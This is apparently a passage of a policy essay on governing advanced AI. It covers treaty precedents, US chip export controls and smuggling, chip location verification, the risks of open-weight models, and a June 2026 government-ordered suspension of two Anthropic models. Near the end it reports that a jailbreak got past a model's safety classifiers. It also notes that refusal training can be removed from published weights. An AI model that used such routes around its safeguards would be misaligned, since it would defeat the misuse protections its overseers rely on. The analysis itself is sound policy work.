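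The CWC is the best precedent for dealing with private companies and harmless uses. Most of its inspections take place at commercial plants, and the American chemical industry supported the treaty, whereas drug companies were wary of the 2001 biological protocol. Its general purpose criterion also offers an alternative to a fixed compute threshold, because a rule based on purpose would not become obsolete when training became cheaper. Such a rule would be harder to apply, though, because a company can train a general model for customer service and discover afterwards that it is good at designing pathogens. The intention behind a training run is therefore a weaker guide to the danger than the intention behind a tonne of nerve agent.

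Emery‑Xu and colleagues see an advantage in the role of private firms, because states often break treaties while companies face courts and fines, even in countries far behind in the technology. They add that governments may take over AI development once they see how powerful it has become. An apparently civilian enterprise may also belong to the state already, as Biopreparat did. They also point out that inspecting a country's cyber weapons may ruin them, because such weapons depend on secrecy, whereas counting its explosives does not make them less useful.

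Speed is probably where these treaties are the poorest model for AI. Iraq's enrichment effort went unnoticed for most of a decade and the Soviet programme for longer, but other states had time to respond because the weapons did not improve themselves. If a secret training run could give a state a decisive lead within months, even the nine months between the OPCW's ultimatum to Syria and the suspension of Syria's vote would be too long. The IAEA bases its deadline on how long a state would need to cheat. That practice is worth copying, but nobody knows how long cheating would take with AI.

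### Non-proliferation with norms of use

Emery‑Xu and colleagues sort proposals for governing AI by who would enforce them and by whether they would restrict development, spread or use. For powerful military technologies, they find only one multilateral approach with a strong historical precedent. They call it NPT+, a non-proliferation regime that states themselves enforce, combined with clear norms about how those who have the technology may use it. The best-known nuclear norm is the taboo on using the bomb at all. Applied to AI, NPT+ would presumably let the leading countries keep their most advanced systems, deny others the means of building them, and limit uses such as attacks on power grids or control of nuclear weapons.

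Emery‑Xu and colleagues think a regime of this sort may be the necessary foundation for governing AI, but they do not claim it would be enough. One alternative is intrusive verification of AI development everywhere. The IAEA is a poor model for that, because it has mostly inspected regional powers, and great powers have not accepted anything comparable. Another is an international monopoly, in which a single body would control the most advanced AI. Many thinkers favoured this solution for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. A monopoly over AI would need less invasive monitoring, since the body's lead would discourage competitors, but member states would give up some sovereignty. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which of the three is most feasible.

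NPT+ is the easiest to imagine because it demands least of the strongest countries, but this is also its main weakness. A non-proliferation regime would help against terrorists and reckless latecomers, but it would leave the leading countries free to race each other, and a leading developer could lose control of an AI system without breaking any rule. The countries left out would want something in return, as they did in 1968, and they would likely be offered access to AI services. Those services would have to run on the supplier's computers, since handing over the weights would give these countries the technology the regime is meant to restrict.

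The supplier list looks like the easiest part to apply to AI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group needs agreement among 48 governments, whereas only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines currently required for the most advanced chips. These machines print circuits onto silicon with very short-wavelength light.

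## American export controls on AI chips

ASML's machines are one of several bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the chips designed by Nvidia, the American market leader. A few companies make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. Barnett adds that new ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature, so rival factories are unlikely to appear without warning. Chips are harder to track once customers have them. But most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which are hard to hide when they draw 100 megawatts each.

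TSMC's factories depend on American tools and software, which gives the United States influence well beyond its borders. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the American government claims authority over advanced chips made with these tools and software anywhere in the world. A server assembled in Malaysia with such a chip remains subject to American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, grants licences and investigates breaches.

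### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Bureau began requiring licences to export advanced chips and the equipment for making them to China. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell just under the limits, and a year later the Bureau changed the limits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the 2023 rule also required sellers to notify the government before exporting some chips just below the limits, and covered Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed another compliant chip, the H20. In 2024 China legally received about one million Nvidia chips, while Huawei, China's leading chip designer, reportedly made 200,000 of its own Ascend 910B chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

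In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but had no replacement ready. This left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that they did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes. Nobody knows how many chips these subsidiaries had received before then. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

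Policy on particular chips changed even faster. The Commerce Department restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. The department wrote this into its rules in January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), sellers had to certify that American buyers had enough chips and that the Chinese customer had adequate security, and an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the product first.

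By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. As of November, only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling them there.

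### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not import the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, and many of the new data centres there served Chinese customers. The 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered selling computing time to such a company.

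A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip usually used for comparison, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. That is less than a tenth of the smallest cluster Barnett mentions for training a frontier model.

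Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips already installed, so an operator that switches from a Thai customer to a Chinese one may need a licence even though no hardware has moved. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is American-owned. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

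The legal basis for the remote access rule is uncertain. The Bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had also urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The House passed that bill, but it has not become law. The Bureau now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly disbelieves this claim, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's assertions about past deployments contestable. A data centre operator with a valuable Chinese contract would have good reason to challenge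 them in court.

### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most careful public estimate, puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI averaged random draws from two models to reach its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The first model uses indictments and press investigations, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced that figure for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second model uses investigations by reporters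 who counted sellers in China and asked how much they trade. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by their likely volumes and added a share for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave about 700,000.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which is largely a guess informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that the equivalent of 452,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025. But ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker support than it looks.

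Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate is higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into as many as 1.5 million chips, which is probably too many because the conversion leaves no power for the rest of the server.

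None of these figures includes rented chips. Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The law on renting was unclear, but smuggling was clearly illegal throughout this period and continued because detection and enforcement failed.

### Prosecutions and a thinly funded Bureau

The US Justice Department has brought roughly six smuggling cases. The largest, announced in March 2026, concerns three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors say an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The accused allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers from the real ones. Grunewald notes that the Bangkok firm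 said to have received the $2.5 billion of servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity to run them, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with the local power supply could have noticed this mismatch before the servers left.

In August 2026 Taiwan charged several people over a scheme that allegedly sent 74 servers to China on paperwork naming Japan as the destination. In October American agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Most of these allegations have not been proved in court. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases, and says that the budget of the agency policing the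 trade is a fraction of the trade's value.

Regulators lack staff and money, so the companies that profit from the sales do much of the checking. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept inspections. However, GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026) reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Supermicro often do the inspections, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

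The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and others, shows how little the American government could establish by itself. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. The government asked Nvidia to audit them, and Nvidia found about 86,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had located "substantially" all of the chips in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Commerce Department agents had been investigating for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department then took over the case in late 2025. About a year later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist, the Entity List.

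Smuggling also pays well enough that modest enforcement will not deter it. Restricted servers sell in China for perhaps one and a half to two times the maker's price. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and resells them for $150 million, with a 25 per cent chance of exposure, Epoch AI's median assumption. If everyone exposed were punished, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make the trade unprofitable on average. If only half were punished, it would have to exceed $400 million. Prison changes this calculation for people within reach of American or Taiwanese courts, but reselling the chips inside China is legal.

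The November rule adds to the Bureau's work by requiring it to license shipments to five more countries and judge which foreign data centres serve Chinese customers. The Bureau expects exporters to keep records of how each data centre checks its customers, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. This shares the work with exporters, but again relies on their honesty.

### Checking where a chip is

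Location verification would let a government check where a chip is without sending anyone to inspect it. The basic method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key and keeps a record that lets others check signatures made with it.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
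4. The server checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip's key produced the answer, and measures how long the answer took.
5. The delay gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip's answer takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It may be much closer, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. Someone could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but could not make it seem nearer. Even a relay placed beside the server would still have to fetch the signature from the real chip.

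A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it, but whether that rules out China depends on where the server is. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away at its closest. The same answer to a server in Taipei would not rule out China, since Shanghai and Hong Kong are both within 1,000 kilometres. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of every one. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, for a best accuracy of about 20 miles, or 32 kilometres. A single server could establish that only if it were close enough to the chip for the round trip to take less than a third of a millisecond.

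This method would have made the alleged Supermicro fraud much harder. A dummy server has no key, so it cannot sign anything, whatever its label. A cheat would have to extract the key from a real chip or tamper with the check. If a chip stops responding, the method can't show whether it is broken, switched off or being smuggled to Hong Kong, so someone has to visit to find out.

A chip's location does not show who is using it. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the example of a server that stays in the same room while its operator rents it first to an authorised customer and then to somebody else. A location check gives the same result both times. Such checks help against smuggling but do almost nothing about remote access, for which the Bureau needs customer records. Finding out what a chip is computing requires other tools.

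*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated location tracking built into hardware as low in readiness, its category for measures without even a working prototype. It rated shipment tracking and periodic data centre inspections as high. Nvidia has since taken a step towards location tracking. On 30 November 2026 it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing, known as "neoclouds", must run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software collects data from the servers and uses message delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. On the two newest generations of chips it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

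Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not announced any penalties. The software runs on servers that the customer controls, so a smuggler could try to disable it. It should be most useful for confirming that honest customers are following the rules, which would let the Bureau concentrate on the rest.

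### Congress and the defence bill

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The semiconductor industry has called such mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible, but that objection became harder to defend once Nvidia required one itself.

Two other bills would tighten the controls. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Match Act would target chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, and would impose controls on the allies' companies if the talks failed. The bill's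 sponsors have softened a ban on servicing machines already in China to a requirement that companies get American permission.

All three measures are attached to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include them in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but they are not yet law. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had a similar measure removed from that year's bill: the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on chips. Support for controls has grown since, partly because of a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for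 China.

A former congressman argues against the chip-control bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He expects chip controls to help Huawei in the same way.

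### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese companies behave as though good chips are scarce. They pay large premiums for smuggled servers and rent others through complicated arrangements. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If Epoch AI's central estimates are right, China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, even counting smuggled chips.

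However, Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, which trail the best closed American models by months. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The former congressman blames the controls for this growth, and they surely contributed, since a company that may lose its foreign supplier has a reason to find another. But the Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying American chips that the US government was willing to let them buy, which suggests that it would be building up Huawei even without the controls. Shipment numbers are also a poor measure of total computing power, because one chip may do several times as much work as another.

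Chinese developers have never faced a tight control, so we cannot infer from the success of their models what one would achieve. They trained on chips bought legally under earlier rules, rented chips and smuggled ones. The evidence fits a control that raised costs and made compute scarcer but left enough for a few strong laboratories. It is unclear how much the control delayed them, if at all. Better training methods will also let those laboratories do more with the chips they have.

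### What a one-sided control adds to commitment

Export controls can work without trust because they require no promise from China. If they slow a rival, they may also make a later agreement easier to police, because a secret programme with fewer chips would take longer to succeed, giving inspectors more time to find it. Smuggling undermines this benefit. Smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s would be enough for several of the largest training clusters Barnett describes, and they are missing from the sales records that inspectors would use to find them.

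The export controls do not limit American AI development. To the Chinese government, they look like an attempt to widen an American lead, and a government that expects to fall behind has more reason to race in secret. The controls could become part of a shared restraint only if the United States also made China an offer, such as access to chips in return for a verified cap on training.

The United States has already suspended one export control in a deal with China. In September 2025 it extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. In November it suspended the extension for a year, and China agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium and other minerals, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The control was useful in bargaining, but China also learned from the deal that restricting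 minerals can win relief from export controls.

The frequent reversals make a larger bargain harder to reach. Threats to cut off chips and promises to supply them are both less credible if the other side expects a new policy within months. A Chinese company that had planned around the H20 would have lost its supply in April 2025 and regained American permission to buy in July, before its own government intervened. Buying domestic chips is a sensible way to guard against decisions by either government, and each chip Huawei sells reduces what Washington can later offer.

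A statute would be harder to reverse than a Bureau rule. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026 for this reason, endorsing a complaint that it would handicap the president's ability to position the United States against China. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the committee still approved it, 42 to 2. Limiting the president's discretion would make the threat more believable, but a president who wanted to exchange chips for Chinese restraint might then need Congress's approval.

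## Models whose weights have been published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the files, pass them on and store them offline, and nobody counts the copies. The developer can take the files down later, but the copies remain. A government that has allowed chip sales can still block later shipments, but people who have copied the weights need nothing more from the developer. If a developer had shared the weights with only a few partners, Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop them spreading, though they could hardly verify that no partner had made another copy.

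The largest models are harder to run than to download. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so it fits on a portable drive. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, suggests 64 or more. Mozilla describes K3 as open but says most people who have it can't run it. But 64 chips are less than one per cent of the 10,000 needed to train a frontier model, by Barnett's low figure. Many companies and universities own 64 chips, and others can rent them. Some smaller open models run on a single chip.

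A company that hosts a model on its own servers can screen requests, refuse dangerous ones and close accounts, but it can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machine. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this with further training. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

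### Ordering a company to delete a model

Proving that a model has been deleted is hard even if it never left the company that trained it. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and developed face recognition software. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused it of using customers' photos for face recognition without proper consent. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the accusation. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 90 days to destroy every model or algorithm it had developed, even partly, from the biometric data of the app's users.

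The company then had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A year later Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, covered the matter in one sentence of its compliance report, writing that it had submitted the required statements on time.

The order also let the FTC check compliance by demanding records within ten days, interviewing any employee who agreed to talk, and sending investigators posing as customers. These powers might well have exposed a company that kept selling a forbidden model, but they would have been little use against an engineer who kept a copy on a drive at home. The legal and institutional tools were both fairly strong, but no technical tool could show that every copy had been deleted.

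Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training creates many copies of the weights, because developers run the model on many chips at once and regularly save its state in case of failure. Even if a tamper-proof log recorded every saved copy, someone might reconstruct the weights from physical traces the hardware gives off as it runs. The developer is best placed to do this because it has the machines.

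A sworn statement was probably enough from Everalbum, which had little to gain from keeping an old face recognition model and could have faced criminal charges for lying. A government that had promised to delete a militarily decisive model would have much more to gain from keeping it and would not fear prosecution. If a model's weights had been published, the regulator would not even know whom to ask for a sworn statement.

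### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put open-weight models 93 days behind closed ones on 3 December 2026. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model scored 368. The first publicly available closed model to score at least 337 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier.

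When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. Over the next 29 days it grew to 93, because the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then drops. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open models trail closed ones by more in cybersecurity than they do overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026, compares them using a version of Epoch AI's capability index that covers only cybersecurity. The leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI puts the average gap across all abilities at four months since January 2026.

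The AI Security Institute tested open models and published its results in July. On 70 separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. The institute also built a simulated company network and had models attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open models were about seven months behind closed ones on this test, though the institute treats the result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months.

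All these figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions were public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model towards a public test, or include its questions in the training data by accident. The comparisons also assume that users have plenty of hardware. In Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top open model, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 below, so somebody with a single chip is further behind than the headline gap suggests. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case developers had more warning than the public.

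### What a few months' warning is worth

People have usually been using an ability in closed models for some months before a similar one appears in an open model. During that time, governments can see how criminals try to misuse the ability while a company can still block them, and software makers can use it to find flaws in their own products.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new closed model can find a kind of software flaw that earlier tools missed. Software makers use it to issue fixes by day 60, and most users have installed them by day 150. If an open model with the same skill appears on day 90, attackers have 60 days to exploit machines that are still vulnerable. If it appears on day 200, roughly the gap that Barry found, most users are already protected.

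Getting fixes to users is especially important because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Faster updates would help defenders make better use of the time before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. So would giving defenders early access to new models, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations but not to the public.

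The gap between closed and open models delays the spread of an ability but does not prevent it. The gap could also close quickly if the leading companies paused and open developers kept going. Open developers might slow down too, because some of them appear to learn from closed models through distillation, training a model on a more capable model's answers. In September Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its models to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has rejected suggestions that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model.

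According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), better defences against distillation have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Chip controls and limits on hosted access may therefore give defenders more time. But cheaper training methods shorten that time, and a stolen copy of a closed model would eliminate it at once.

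### Limits on the export and use of Chinese models

Trivium China, a research firm, observed in July 2026 that Beijing was moving to limit the spread of its open models abroad while Washington was moving to limit their spread in the United States. On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export the state bans or licenses. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the draft, reports that it would ban the export of six and require licences for the other 17. The proposed bans cover technologies such as AI for generating malicious code to attack sensitive systems.

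The weights and other core technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no released Chinese model was thought to have met the first test, since the largest had used about a fifth of the required compute. Four had met the second, which a developer could avoid by building a slightly smaller model. The third is vague enough to catch many models, because the ranking could be based on performance, safety, number of users or something else.

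The draft rules would exempt technology that is already public. This is sensible because an export licence cannot recall a file that people abroad have already downloaded. But ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The draft could therefore speed up the releases it is meant to supervise.

Even afterwards, the rules might not stop many releases. A commerce ministry spokesperson told Global Times that open-source development would qualify for automatic licences, which let an export proceed once the company has registered it. A temporary registration duty is already in force, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open releases by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)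 explains that the licence requirements would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. For now, the system mainly gives officials notice of what companies are about to publish, so they can object before the weights are public.

American limits on the use of Chinese models could make American companies less dependent on Chinese developers, but they would not affect a criminal who had already downloaded the weights. If American developers published open models to replace the Chinese ones, they would add to the number of capable models whose weights are available.

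### The case for publishing weights

Open models make AI cheaper and give customers more choice. Mozilla found that open-weight models made up eight of the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. The best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on one index, at 60 per cent of the price. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, costs fall a lot once an open model can do a given task, but the best closed models keep their advantage on newer and more valuable tasks.

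Open weights also make users less dependent on a few firms. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists control over data, deployment and running costs among the attractions for businesses. The developer cannot change or withdraw a downloaded model, whereas users can suddenly lose access to a hosted one, as happened with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

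Published weights let researchers examine a model's internal workings, alter them and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. But most published models are only partly open. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can study such a model closely but cannot fully reproduce how its developer made it.

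Strong open models also weaken the case for restricting closed ones. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* cites Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick's suggestion that they could make the US government question whether to slow American companies with reviews before release. If an equally capable model is free to download, holding back a closed one protects very little. This argument doesn't apply to closed models that no open model has matched yet.

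If a model adds little to what people can already download, withholding its weights would give up the benefits of openness for almost no gain in safety. The case for withholding them is much stronger when the model would make a dangerous ability freely available for the first time.

### Who decides before release

A developer can offer a model through its own servers before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, announcing it in mid-July and publishing the weights later that month, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). A few weeks gives a developer little time to learn how people misuse a model. In a slower staged release, the developer would first give access to selected testers, then to the public, and publish the weights only if neither stage revealed serious problems. It could return to an earlier stage at any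 time before publishing the weights.

Some Chinese companies have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models. Removing an ability is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, but someone with enough data and chips could try to teach it again. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published GLM-5.3 in August. The warnings presumably helped those organisations, but GLM-5.3 was still able to attack Firefox in Epoch AI's test.

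Outside reviewers could test a model before its weights are published. They would need to test it with its safeguards removed and after some further training, because some downloaders will make those changes. A review restrains a developer only if somebody can refuse permission. In the United States nobody clearly has that power, so in most cases the developer decides whether to publish. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that a June 2026 executive order on advanced AI expressly declines to authorise mandatory approval before release, and that state laws require companies to report or disclose information but do not give officials the power to halt a system.

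A licensing body would have to decide what evidence justifies a refusal and how a developer could appeal. It would also have to review its refusals regularly, since withholding a model achieves little once someone else has published an equally capable one.

The possibility that a developer elsewhere will publish its model's weights also limits what one country's regulator can achieve. Suppose five developers in different countries have equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of publishing. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so at least one model's weights will probably be published even though each developer is likely to hold back. A cautious developer may also reason that somebody else will publish anyway, so it might as well be first.

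## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models, and what has stopped other AI systems

Withdrawing a hosted model is much easier than recalling published weights. In June 2026, an order from the American government led Anthropic to cut off every user of its two most capable models within hours. No AI law gave any official the power to stop a model, so the Commerce Department used export controls. The government and the company then had to work out how to resume service.

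### Four days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, to leave a margin for error.

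Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon took its findings to the government on Thursday evening. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

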